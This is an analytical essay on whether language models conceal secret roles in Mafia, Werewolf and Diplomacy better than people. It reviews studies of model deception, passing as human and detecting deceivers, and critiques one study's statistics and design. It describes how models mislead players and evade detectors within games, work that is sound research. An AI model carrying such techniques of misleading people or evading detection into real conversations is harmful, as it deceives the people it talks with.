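# Do language models hide a role in conversation better than people do?

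## What does it mean for a language model to blend in?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a plausible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people use one by typing messages to it. Researchers have placed these models in conversations where someone has something to hide, such as party games with secret roles, chats in which a person must say whether the other party is a machine, and interrogations. They wanted to know how well a model can mislead the people or other models in the conversation, and whether it does so better than a person would.

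Studies disagree about whether language models hide a role better than people do. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) concluded in *Hidden in Plain Text* that models blend in better than people at Mafia, a game in which hidden killers try to avoid being voted out. Other researchers have found models easier to spot than people, or worse at keeping up a deception. Some of this conflict is real, but some of it comes from the phrase "blend in", which can mean that nobody learns which side a player is on, or that nobody notices the player is a machine.

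The question grew out of research on games. Meta's Cicero negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy in 2022, and O'Gara's Hoodwinked had models play a text game of murder and voting in 2023. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) included both among the early cases of machine deception in *AI Deception*. Software for playing Werewolf, also called Mafia, came out in the same years. As Kao and colleagues point out, several environments for such games had players speak in turn or in random order, unlike friends playing together. Another, Werewolf Arena, had players bid for the chance to speak, but it rated models only against each other, so its ratings don't show whether even the best model plays well by human standards. Comparisons with people in free-running chat followed in 2025 and 2026.

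### How a model joins a group chat

A chatbot replies when someone writes to it. In a group chat, anyone may speak at any time, so a program has to prompt the model repeatedly to decide whether to post or stay quiet. Researchers use the word "agent" for a model that runs in such a loop and chooses an action on each pass.

Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built the design that Kao and colleagues later adapted. Their program repeatedly prompts the model with the state of the game, including the conversation so far and its timings, and instructs it to answer either "send" or "wait". If the model answers "wait", the loop starts again. If it answers "send", the program calls the model a second time to write the message, then delays posting it for as long as a person would need to type it, at one word per second. The message doesn't account for anything other players post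 in the meantime, much as happens when a person is typing. Eckhaus and colleagues also steered how much the agent talked. With *n* players still active, the prompt encouraged the agent to speak if it had sent less than 1/*n* of the messages and to listen if it had sent more.

Kao and colleagues dropped the steering and added a prompt for voting. Each prompt gives the agent a name, the rules, a secret role and the transcript. A player on the innocent side sees only the public talk and the roles of players already out, while a killer also sees everyone's role and the killers' private talk. The agent has no other information, so small choices of wording matter. At first, the daytime and night-time ballots both used the phrase "vote for", and one killer's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the night ballot for the daytime one. The researchers changed the wording to "lynch" by day and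 "kill" by night.

### A day and a night of Mafia

In social deduction games, a minority with secret roles tries to avoid exposure by the majority. The best known is Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff devised in 1986. In the version that Kao and colleagues used, two of ten players are mafia and eight are bystanders, and only the mafia know who is who. Each day, everyone talks for two and a half minutes and then votes. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and ties are broken at random. Everyone then sees who voted for whom and what role the eliminated player had. Each night, the mafia confer privately for a minute and choose a bystander to kill. The bystanders win when no mafia remain, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players. The bystanders can lose after three wrong votes in a row. Werewolf replaces the mafia and bystanders with wolves and villagers, and often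 adds special roles, such as a seer who can inspect other players.

In this invented game, Omar and Ruth are the mafia. On the first day nobody has any evidence, and Ines writes that Omar is very quiet. Omar answers, "just reading. has anyone said anything useful yet?" Paul, an excitable bystander, has already accused three people. Ruth writes, "silence is a bit odd, but Paul has gone after three of us in one minute." Paul protests that somebody has to start. Six players vote for Paul, and everyone then learns that he was a bystander. That night Omar proposes killing Ines. Ruth objects that killing his only accuser would make him look guilty, so they kill Leo, who had hardly spoken. Eight players remain the next morning, two of them mafia, and Ines now has Ruth's remark and the list of votes to think about.

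Neither Omar nor Ruth has said anything false.

### Deception, lying and equivocation

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs in order to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. Under this definition, a machine deceives if it shows a regular pattern of behaviour that would count as deceptive in a human being, whether or not it literally has beliefs or goals. This suits the studies of games, because researchers can score a match without settling what goes on inside the model.

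Lying is narrower than deception. On the standard philosophical definition, given in *Lying and Deception*, you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. Several philosophers now dispute that the intent is necessary, but either way a lie needs a statement, so nobody can lie by omission, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes. Much deception therefore involves no lie. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* lists true but misleading statements, actions that convey a false impression, and the deliberate withholding of information that leads somebody to a false conclusion.

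Ruth's remark about Paul is a true statement that misleads. Omar's reply is equivocation, which is vague or evasive speech that misleads without stating a falsehood. Plain concealment, where a player keeps quiet to avoid being found out, is harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether deception must create false beliefs or can also consist of keeping people from true ones. If it must create false beliefs, a silent mafia player has deceived nobody when the others simply fail to work out the player's role.

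Kao and colleagues count everything a mafia player says as a lie, because the role is deceptive. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 5,404 public utterances by models in Chinese Werewolf games, does not. A wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken, so the paper claims only to describe language that goes with a role. This is the safer reading, because a detector may identify mafia players from such language without detecting any lies.

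All of this deception is also assigned, meaning that the prompt or the rules call for it. An agent that misleads the other players in Mafia is following instructions, so a high score at the game doesn't measure how often a model misleads people when nobody has asked it to.

### Hiding a role, passing as human, persuading

Hiding a role means keeping others from learning which side you are on, whether or not they know you are a machine. Passing as human means keeping them from learning that you are a machine. Persuading means changing what they believe or do. Everyone may know that a player is a program without knowing its side, and sounding human doesn't guarantee that a player will survive the first day's vote. A persuader may need neither skill. A lawyer in court, for example, is open about whose side she is on. In Mafia, players usually hide and persuade at the same time, because the best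 way for Ruth to stay hidden is to get the others to vote for Paul.

The agent tested by Eckhaus and colleagues blended in in one of these senses but not another: it won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as bystander, but mostly failed to pass for a person. They ran 21 games with 64 human participants and put one agent, built on a small Llama model, into each game. The players knew that one of them was an AI but not which one. After each game the researchers asked the humans to name the machine, and 59.6% got it right. The average game had just under eight players, so a human guessing at random among the others would have been right about 15% of the time, and people did about four times better than that. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless read the result as a sign that people struggle to detect the agent.

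### What the scores measure

Researchers use three kinds of score, and none of them isolates a single ability.

The most direct measure of blending in is how often a detector identifies the deceiver from the conversation. The detector may be a person, another model or a trained classifier, and a lower hit rate counts as better deception. In a game with two mafia, single-match accuracy is the share of games in which the detector names at least one of them, and exact-match accuracy is the share in which it names both. The result depends on the detector as much as on the deceiver, since a poor detector makes every deceiver look skilled. Models used as detectors also have their own biases. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, had eight language models make 4,800 judgments of whether statements were true, and found a bias towards believing them.

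Win rate has the advantage of being determined by the game's outcome, but it measures a team's success rather than an individual's. A bad mafia player can win because of a good partner, and a silent bystander can win because the other bystanders play well. Players also get voted out for reasons other than saying something false. In the games of Eckhaus and colleagues, the most talkative player of the day was the most likely to be voted out, so an agent that keeps its message count near the average benefits regardless of what it writes.

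Blending in can also be measured by the other players' ratings. In the same study, participants rated the agent on a scale from 1 to 5, giving it 2.63 for similarity to a human, 2.99 for the relevance of its messages and 3.19 for their timing. By then they had been told which player was the machine, which may have lowered its score for similarity to a human. They rated only the agent, so we can't tell whether human players would have scored higher than 2.63.

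Each of these scores should be compared with chance, the score that random guessing would earn. In the ten-player game, which has two mafia, there are 45 possible pairs of players. Of these, 17 include at least one mafia member, and only one includes both. Naming two players at random therefore scores 17/45, or 37.8%, on single match and 1/45, or 2.2%, on exact match. (Kao and colleagues ran a million simulated guesses and got 37.77% and 2.20%.) Chance also depends on the number of players. With two mafia, random single-match accuracy is 52% in a seven-player game and 32% in a twelve-player game, so a detector that scores 50% is below chance with seven players but well above it with twelve.

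To tell whether models hide a role better than people do, we need a human baseline, which is the score of people on the same task under the same conditions. A chance level shows only whether there is any signal to find. In the Werewolf study by Cui and colleagues, five models judged from single utterances whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so the wolves did show some signs of their role. But all the players were models, and human wolves might show more signs. Cui and colleagues note that without human players they cannot attribute the signs to language models in particular.

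### How well people catch one another

Outside games, psychologists have measured human lie detection for decades. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about forty people judged sixteen short messages, each from a different stranger, without a polygraph, training or other help. Usually half of the messages were lies. On average the judges classified 53.98% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The best group in any study reached 73% and the worst 31%. The average margin over chance is small, but Bond and DePaulo did not consider the skill negligible because, by their estimate, the effect is larger than most that social psychologists study.

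People recognised 61.34% of the truthful messages but only 47.55% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Psychologists call this truth bias. Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in *I Told You So!*, where they presented 246 people with eight accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented, as video, sound or written transcript. Participants judged 59.15% of the true accounts and 38.41% of the false ones correctly, which averages slightly below chance. Those who read transcripts did no better than those who watched or listened, which is relevant to Mafia studies, where the detector has only text.

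One explanation for such poor results is that people look for the wrong signs. Another is that good signs hardly exist. Hartwig and Bond (2011) set out to test these explanations against each other in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, cites their work for the finding that people do rely more on the more informative cues, which favours the second explanation. Accuracy also depends heavily on the speaker. Some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere, and nearly every judge gets them wrong. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that judgments depend more on the liar than on the judge. If the same is true of language models, an experiment in which one model plays every deceiver has in a sense sampled only one speaker, however many games it runs.

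Levine's own explanation is truth-default theory, which he set out in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014). He argues that people believe what they are told without weighing each statement, and consider deception only when something prompts them to, such as a motive, an implausible detail, a warning or a researcher's questionnaire. Because most people are honest most of the time, this habit serves them well, though it leaves them open to the occasional liar. On this view, the 54% accuracy found in lie-detection studies overstates how often people notice lies in ordinary life, because every subject was prompted to look for them. Levine's favourite example is the assistants whom psychologists often plant in experiments to pose as fellow subjects. Real subjects almost never suspect them, and he writes that accuracy in these cases is near zero.

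Suspicion alone does not fix this. Levine reports that it makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and that the two changes roughly cancel out. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many of the messages are lies. If Bond and DePaulo's judges had kept the same hit rates for truths and lies, they would have scored about 60% when nine messages in ten were honest and about 49% when nine in ten were lies. According to Levine, people do better when they use evidence, which means knowing the situation, asking who has a motive to lie, and checking statements against facts.

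Votes and deaths in Mafia supply some of that evidence, and players know from the start that killers are present. The 54% from studies of strangers on video therefore can't replace a human baseline measured in the game. A warning also matters when a model tries to pass as human. Eckhaus and colleagues told their players that one of them was a machine, and 59.6% then identified it. If Levine is right, far fewer would have thought to look for a machine without being told.

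## Does the Mafia study show that models deceive better than humans?

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models blend in better than people and therefore deceive better. They base this on one comparison, in which a language model read transcripts of Mafia games and tried to name the two mafia players. It succeeded less often when models had played than when people had. This doesn't support their conclusion, because the gap is small enough to be luck, and the two sets of games differ in so many other ways that even a large gap would be weak evidence.

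### How the comparison worked

Kao and colleagues ran 35 games with no human players. Each game had ten agents that used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The agents waited, wrote and voted in a loop, using a scheduler prompt, a generator prompt and a voting prompt.

The human games come from an older experiment by Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), described in *Putting the Con in Context*. They recruited 460 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each participant watched a video about the rules, passed a quiz and waited for enough others to arrive, then received a false name and a role. Participants earned $2.50, plus $5 an hour for waiting. Ibraheem and colleagues kept 44 games for analysis, and Kao and colleagues used 28 games from this collection. The example messages date from November 2018, so chatbots like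 today's could not have written them.

People in these games wrote little. The 44 games contain 2,162 messages, about 49 per game, and many are greetings or jokes. One player's reason for accusing Mandy was that Mandy is an evil name. But the mafia tried to deceive the others. Some said it was too early to vote anyone out, although they knew everybody's role. Others cast suspicion on a player they knew was innocent, or invented a motive. One, for example, suggested that a bystander had killed Erin because she had accused him the day before. The mafia won twice as often as the bystanders.

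The detector was GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. Kao and colleagues removed the players' roles from each transcript but left in the conversation, the votes and the names of the dead. They then asked the detector to name the two mafia players and give its reasons. They did this several times per game, each time showing the detector everything up to the end of a given day. This produced about three judgments per game on average, with 111 in total for the models and 87 for the people.

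Picking two of the ten players at random would identify at least one mafia player 37.8% of the time (1 − 28/45) and both 2.2% of the time (1/45).

| What the detector named | Model games | Human games | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia player, all days | 52.3% (58 of 111) | 58.6% (51 of 87) | 37.8% |
| At least one, transcripts up to day 4 | 78% | 62.5% | 37.8% |
| Both mafia players, all days | lower than for people | 12.6% (11 of 87) | 2.2% |

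The detector beat random guessing on both sets of games, so both contained some trace of who was mafia.

### Could the gap be luck?

The gap in the top row is 6.4 percentage points. A two-proportion test estimates how often a gap at least this large would occur by chance if the detector were equally good at both kinds of game. Pooling the two sets gives a hit rate of 109/198, or 55.1%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.551 × 0.449 × (1/111 + 1/87)), or 7.1 points. The observed gap is 0.89 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they claim a difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 points in the models' favour to about 7 points in the people's favour.

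This test also makes *p* too low, because it treats all 198 judgments as independent when they come from only 63 games. A detector that picks the wrong suspects after reading the first two days of a game will often pick them again after reading the third. If it always gave the same verdict on the same game, the sample would effectively be 35 games against 28, and *p* would rise to about 0.61. The right value is somewhere between the test's figure and 0.61.

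The comparison used 35 games on one side and 28 on the other, too few to reliably detect the 6.4-point gap that Kao and colleagues report. An experiment would need about 960 independent games on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. With 35 and 28 games, an experiment has that chance only if the true gap is around 35 points.

The models weren't harder to detect on every day, either. The abstract describes the result as consistent "regardless of the game days", but on day 4 the detector caught at least one mafia player in 78% of the model transcripts and 62.5% of the human ones. This reversal is no evidence that people hide better, because few games last that long. Yoo and Kim (2024), who used the same human games in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, found that 14 of the 38 usable ones reached a fourth day. The 62.5% could be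 as few as five transcripts out of eight. Day 4 raises the models' average detection rate, so the gap on earlier days is probably wider than the average gap, but the small samples are a reason for caution there too.

### Clues that the rules supply

A detector can do better than a random pair without reading any of the conversation. The mafia kill bystanders at night, so anyone who dies at night is almost certainly innocent, and a detector that never names a night victim has fewer players to choose from.

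This matters because the two sets of games start differently. The human games open at night, with a killing before anyone has spoken in public, while the model games open by day. By the end of any given day, a human transcript therefore shows one more certain bystander than a model transcript does. In a ten-player game, a random guess among the remaining candidates would name at least one mafia player this often:

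| End of day | Game that opens by day (models) | Game that opens at night (people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 52.4% |

On each of these days, the human game is easier by four to six points, which is nearly all of the reported gap. The 44 human games also averaged slightly fewer than ten players, which makes guessing a little easier still.

On day 4, a detector can infer even more from the rules alone. If the players of a ten-player game vote out a bystander on each of the first three days, three more bystanders will have died at night, leaving two mafia and two bystanders, and the mafia win. A fourth day happens only if the players have already voted out one of the mafia, but not both, since that would also have ended the game. So exactly one of the first three players voted out was mafia, and a detector that names two of those three at random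 will catch the mafia player two times out of three. This 66.7% is higher than the detector's actual score on the human games that reached day 4.

Silence also helps a detector identify bystanders in the human games. Of the 421 people who played, 72 never wrote a message, and 69 of those were bystanders. Ibraheem and colleagues left silent players out of their own tests because they are so easy to classify. Crossing two silent players off a list of ten raises the success rate of a random guess among the rest from 37.8% to 46.4%. The model agents talked so much that few can have been silent, so the detector could rarely use this shortcut on them.

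It is unclear how much GPT-4-Turbo took advantage of any of this. A detector could just as well treat silence as suspicious, which would lower its score on the human games. In the two examples of its reasoning that Kao and colleagues print, it named a player who had been voted out and never the one who had died at night, which is what a detector that understood the rules would do, but two examples are too few to settle the matter. Either way, the comparison was unfair because the detector didn't have the same head start in both sets of games.

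### The score depends on who reads the transcript

Kao and colleagues measured whether a guess included at least one mafia player and whether it included both. They took these measures from the same line of work as Yoo and Kim, who had already used a language model to find the mafia in the human games. Yoo and Kim replaced the players' names with labels such as P0 and P1, shuffled the labels for every transcript, and removed dead players' roles. They gave GPT-4 the rules and the game up to a certain day, and told it to reason step by step and name the two most likely mafia players. They cut the 15 games in their test set into 31 transcripts.

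GPT-4 named at least one mafia player in 80.65% of these transcripts and both in 19.35%. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, scored 41.94% and 0%. BERT, a much smaller language model that Yoo and Kim trained on 23 of the other games, scored 56.13% and 10.32%. Random guessing among twelve candidates named at least one mafia player about 33% of the time.

The hidden roles in the same 15 games therefore look easy or almost impossible to detect, depending on the detector. Kao and colleagues' detector scored 58.6% on human games from the same collection, 22 points below Yoo and Kim's GPT-4 detector. The two teams used different selections of games and different prompts, and the samples are small, so the cause of the difference is unknown. But it is more than three times the gap between models and people, so a different detector might well have widened, closed or reversed that gap.

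*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same human collection but measures the share of players whose role a method labels correctly. Labelling two of ten players as mafia at random gets 68% of the labels right on average, because most players are bystanders. A language model that read the chat and the public record of eliminations scored between 56% and 72%, depending on how much of the chat it saw and the scoring method. This is close to the score from random labelling, so by this measure the human mafia hid about as well as anyone could.

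The people who played the games did hardly better at finding the mafia. Yoo and Kim found that about 31% of bystanders' votes overall were for a mafia player. On day 2 the figure was a third, which is what random voting would give in a ten-player game with both mafia still in it, since a bystander then has six other players to choose from. When Yoo and Kim asked GPT-4 to name one living player as mafia, it was right 45.16% of the time. So the human mafia fooled the bystanders, but did worse against a program that read the game later, only up to the same day, and that they had no reason to think about. Kao and colleagues measured only how well a program could identify the mafia after the game, and had no people read the games played by models.

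### Accusations, votes and lies

The detector also reads what everyone else says about the mafia, so its score partly measures how well the bystanders judge the other players. It can copy their suspicions if they accuse the right players, but it will also copy their mistakes if they are easily misled.

Yoo and Kim tested how much the votes matter by removing them from the transcripts, and GPT-4's rate of naming at least one mafia player fell from 80.65% to 64.52%. When they left only the votes, it fell to 22.58%, which is below random guessing. Votes seem to help a reader who also has the conversation but to be misleading on their own.

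Xu and colleagues' program listed every assignment of roles that the known facts of a game allowed, then chose the most likely one. With the facts alone, the chosen assignment got 90% of the roles right. Adding the players' suspicions and votes, which were often wrong, lowered this to 76%. A second measure, which averages over all the possible assignments, rose slightly, from 70% to 73%.

An error in one of the model games shows how the bystanders affect the result. The mafia were Stevie and River, but the detector named River and Ronny, a bystander. It suspected Ronny mainly because several players had voted for him over several rounds. The detector had adopted the other players' mistaken suspicion, which the mafia may have caused or the bystanders may have formed on their own.

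In the other game, a bystander called Elliot correctly accused River of being mafia and voted against him. The detector treated this as evidence that Elliot was mafia. Kao and colleagues point out that this makes little sense, since mafia players rarely vote against each other, but they still take the error as a sign of how subtly the agents deceive. The error is better evidence that GPT-4-Turbo reasons badly about Mafia.

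GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo also come from the same company. A detector may classify text from a closely related model as innocent because the text resembles its own. Or it may identify mafia players more easily because both models learned similar patterns of mafia play. The experiment used only one detector, so it can't show which of these happened, if either.

Kao and colleagues also conclude that text must contain cues that separate lies from truth, because the detector beat chance. They count everything a mafia player says as a lie, and their conclusion follows only if that is correct. A detector that uses votes, deaths and silence to find the mafia may not have detected any lies.

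### Ten players with one voice

When the detector misjudged games played by models, it often found typical signs of mafia behaviour in innocent agents. Kao and colleagues attribute this to the mafia agents acting so much like bystanders that the detector could not tell them apart. But the bystanders could equally have sounded like mafia, which would also lower the detector's score.

A simple program could post "let's look carefully at the voting patterns" once a minute and vote at random, whatever its role. If copies of it filled all ten seats, a detector could learn nothing about their roles from the conversation, so apart from the clues in the rules it would do no better than chance. By the measure that Kao and colleagues use, this program would deceive better than GPT-4o and people, even though it has no skill at deception. If one copy played with nine people who were greeting each other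 and joking about Mandy, everyone would notice it within a minute or two.

GPT-4o is far more capable than that, but the set-up tends to have the same effect. All ten agents run on the same model, and their instructions differ mainly in the name and the role. In the detector's summaries, agents on both sides talk about subtle cues, shifts in engagement and the need to analyse the votes. A mafia agent needs to do very little to blend in, because the others already talk the way it does.

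A shared style, however, should make the effect of a role easier to notice, because nothing else varies. Among people, differences in temperament obscure that effect. Ibraheem and colleagues trained a language model to rank players by how likely they were to be mafia. In one game it ranked an innocent player first, with a probability of 98%, because that player kept naming and accusing others, which mafia players do more often. Ten copies of GPT-4o don't differ in temperament, so if being mafia noticeably changed how they spoke, a good detector ought to pick it up.

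The reply is correct but incomplete. The modest score on the model games suggests either that the role changed GPT-4o's speech only a little or that GPT-4-Turbo was poor at spotting the change. But a role can have little effect on speech either because a skilled deceiver works out what an innocent player would say and says it, or because a model produces much the same strategic commentary in any role, which takes no skill at deception. This detector would give both the same score. They would behave differently in a group where the bystanders don't sound like language models, but Kao and colleagues ran no such games.

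### Seventy times as many words

The model games are also far longer, averaging about 29,500 words against about 430 for the human games. Yoo and Kim report a lower average for their human games, about 212 words. GPT-4-Turbo therefore had to read much more text to find the two mafia players in a model game.

Kao and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the detector may have lost track of details in the long transcripts, which would have made the agents look better at hiding. They reply that the detector became more accurate as it saw more days of a game. If length were a problem, they argue, more text should have made it less accurate. They add that Yoo and Kim also found that accuracy rose with more information.

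The reply does not rule out the problem. Each extra day adds words, but also votes, deaths and the deductions that the rules allow. The rise with each day shows only that the gain from this evidence outweighs any loss from the added length. That loss could still be large enough to explain a 6.4-point gap between long and short transcripts. The support from Yoo and Kim is also weak. In their main test, GPT-4's rate of naming at least one mafia player went from 80% on day 2 to 75% on day 3 and 100% on day 4, and only four transcripts reached day 4. When they asked for a single name, the rate rose steadily from 33% to 50% to 75%, but the last figure comes from the same four transcripts.

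Long inputs can worsen a model's performance even when it can find all the facts it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short maths, coding and general-knowledge problems. They also asked the models to recite the facts, to check that the models could still find them. At 30,000 tokens (word fragments), a small Llama model recited the facts perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. A game of Mafia played by models is longer, at roughly 40,000 tokens, but well within the 128,000 that GPT-4-Turbo accepts.

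The size of the effect varies widely. When Du and colleagues used blank space as the filler, GPT-4o lost nothing on simple sums and at most 8.5 points on school maths problems. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on general knowledge at the greatest length, and Gemini improved on school maths. GPT-4o is the closest of these models to the Mafia detector, and a loss in its range would be enough to produce the whole gap. But adding blank space to a maths problem is very different from adding another day of argument to a Mafia game, so the result shows only that the worry is reasonable.

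Length also gives the detector an advantage, because an agent that writes some 3,000 words has many more chances to slip up than a person who writes 43. One could argue that the agents must be good at hiding their roles if the detector did no better against them with nearly seventy times as much text. This is the best argument for Kao and colleagues' conclusion, though they don't make it. It assumes that the extra words carry extra information about roles. If most of them repeat the same talk of engagement and voting patterns, they give the detector little extra evidence.

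Longer human games exist. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018) collects over 700 games played on an internet forum, in which the average player wrote 3,940 words per game, somewhat more than a GPT-4o agent did. Using these games as the human baseline would remove most of the difference in length, but it would introduce other differences, because forum games have more complicated rules and players can spend longer on each post.

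### A design that would isolate the deceiver

In Kao and colleagues' comparison, both the mafia and the bystanders change from people to models. Separating the effects of these two changes requires four kinds of game, one for each combination of human or model mafia with human or model bystanders.

| | Human bystanders | Model bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| **Human mafia** | the games of Ibraheem and colleagues | needed |
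| **Model mafia** | needed | the games of Kao and colleagues |

Comparing within a column keeps the bystanders the same, so any difference comes from the mafia. The left-hand column matters most because it shows whether a model can hide among people. Eckhaus and colleagues put a single agent among human players, which is close to the missing game in that column, but in their design the agent's mafia partner would be human. The right-hand column would show whether agents of one kind make each other harder to detect. If human mafia are easy to spot among model bystanders and model mafia aren't, uniform speech explains much of the result.

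*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) applies part of this idea to models alone. It uses Mini-Mafia, a simplified game in which a killer, a detective and an ordinary villager argue after one night. The experimenters put each model in one role and a fixed model in the other two, then played 100 games for each combination. A model's results depended heavily on the other players. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini won 95 games with one set of players and 59 with another. The 35 games among copies of GPT-4o cover only one set of players, so their win and detection rates may not hold for any other.

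Each player should also play both roles. A detector could rate how suspicious each player seems as mafia and as bystander, and the experimenters could compare the two ratings. A player who always sounds shifty, or always sounds like a language model, would get similar ratings in both roles. A small difference might not reflect skill, though, so the experimenters should also record what the other players believe. A good deceiver makes the bystanders more confident in something false, while the program that only posts about voting patterns wouldn't change their beliefs.

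All the games should open in the same phase, have the same number of players and limit how much each player can write. The transcripts should go to several detectors from different companies and to human readers, with and without the votes. If the models hide better than people from all of them, the models are probably better at hiding, but if they do so only from GPT-4-Turbo, the result probably depends on that detector.

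The number of games needed depends on the smallest difference the experimenters want to detect. Detecting a gap of 15 points would take about 170 games in each condition, and a gap of 6.4 points would take the roughly 960 calculated above. Both figures assume that each game is counted once, on a day fixed in advance. At the $2.50 per player per game that Ibraheem and colleagues paid, 960 games with ten people and 960 with eight people and two agents would cost about $43,000, excluding any pay for waiting.

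## What happened in other games that compared models with people?

In other games, language models have often won about as many matches as people, and one model trained on expert play may also pass for a person. But none of these studies shows that models hide a role better than people do, because they involve few games and most of their measures depend on something besides hiding.

The games also test different abilities. Players of Mafia, Werewolf and Secret Hitler hide a role. In the board game Diplomacy, everyone knows who commands which country, and players hide only their plans. Several researchers asked the people in a game to identify the machines, which tests whether a model can pass as human.

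### Winning against people

The agent that Eckhaus and colleagues built matched the human players' win rate at Mafia, but this is weak evidence that it hid a role well, because it rarely had a role to hide. Most of the 21 games had two mafia among seven or eight players, so an agent that gets its role at random would be mafia in about a quarter of them, or about five games. If it won three of those five, its true win rate as mafia could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

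Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, got a stronger result by training a model specifically for Werewolf. Seventeen experienced players provided 331 recorded games, with written reasons for their speeches, votes and night-time actions, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these records. The model then played with and against a range of other models. The researchers labelled its individual moves as good or bad instead of simply rewarding wins, because a player can do well and still lose. They then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to make the good moves more likely and the bad ones less likely. KTO needs only one label per move, while many similar techniques need a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. A wolf got credit for attacking someone with a special role, for example, and a speech counted as bad if the other players then voted the speaker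 out. The training therefore favoured speech that didn't arouse suspicion, whatever the speaker's role.

The finished model, MaKTO, played with 14 people who each had over 1,000 games of experience. Each game had three wolves and six players on the villagers' side, including a seer, a witch who can save or poison a player, and a guard who can protect one. In 20 of these games, MaKTO played every member of one side and people played the other. It won 7 of 10 games as the wolves and 5 of 10 as the villagers, so the human wolves also won 5 of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two sets of wolves about 65% of the time. The two sets also faced different opponents, since MaKTO's wolves played against people and the human wolves played against MaKTO. A proper human baseline would need human wolves to play against human villagers.

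In these games, all the players on one side were machines, so anyone who could tell the machines from the people also knew everybody's role. To hide their roles, the machines therefore had to pass as human. Ye and colleagues hadn't told the players that machines were taking part, and MaKTO's seven wins as the wolves suggest that people rarely worked out roles this way. Players who expected machines might have done better.

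Ye and colleagues also ran 30 games with mixed teams, in which two to seven people played alongside MaKTO, GPT-4o and other models. MaKTO's side won 61.8% of the time, while the human players averaged 54%. The standard error of MaKTO's score is 8.3 points, so the gap is about what luck alone would produce. The score also combines MaKTO's games as a wolf and as a villager, so it doesn't measure how well MaKTO hid its role.

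How well models compare with people depends a great deal on who the people are. In 51 recorded games among experienced players, Ye and colleagues found that 76.7% of the villagers' votes were for a wolf. In the games among online workers that Kao, Vats and Davis used, only about 31% were. The seer explains some of this difference, since villagers with a seer have better information. But a model that hides as well as a typical wolf among online workers might soon be voted out by people who have played a thousand games.

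Winning can also have little to do with talk. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta published in 2022. Cicero predates ChatGPT and combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves. In Diplomacy, seven players command European powers, negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time. The researchers ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the other seats, and Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win.

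Cicero won because it planned its moves well. To measure how much talking had helped, the researchers ran another 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. Some of the talking copies sent ordinary English, some sent only messages about moves, and some sent random messages taken from old games. The most useful kind of message gained a player 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) compared with random messages, and the true gain could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres.

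### Passing as human

In the games run by Eckhaus and colleagues, people identified the agent about four times as often as they would have by guessing. With roughly 140 answers, luck can't explain that gap. But the agent resembled people in some ways. It sent an average of 4.28 messages a day, compared with 4.54 for a person, and its timing was similar.

But its messages were much longer, averaging 10.67 words against 4.19 for people, despite a prompt to write short, informal messages with slang. The agent also repeated itself more often and used about twice as many different words per game. If individual players' average message lengths roughly follow a bell curve, picking the player with the longest messages would find the machine in about 85% of games. The players did considerably worse than this, perhaps because they were busy looking for the mafia.

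Eckhaus and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the agent's messages from people's. Its F1 score was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. An F1 score combines the share of flagged messages that came from the agent with the share of the agent's messages that the classifier flagged. The result suggests that almost all of the agent's messages could be told apart from people's, but the figure may be too high. The same method told mafia messages from bystander messages with an F1 of 0.88, which is suspiciously high given how badly people and models usually do at this. The classifier turned each message into about a thousand numbers and had only 2,558 messages to learn from, so it could have partly memorised them. If the researchers tested it on the same messages they used to train it, the score is much weaker evidence that it could recognise the agent's messages.

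Ye and colleagues had each human player judge whether every other player was a person or a machine. The judges correctly identified GPT-4o as a machine 76.6% of the time, an earlier version of MaKTO that had learned only to imitate the recorded games 53.0% of the time, and the final MaKTO 48.9% of the time. Imitating people therefore seems to account for most of the improvement over GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is a different model and other differences may have contributed.

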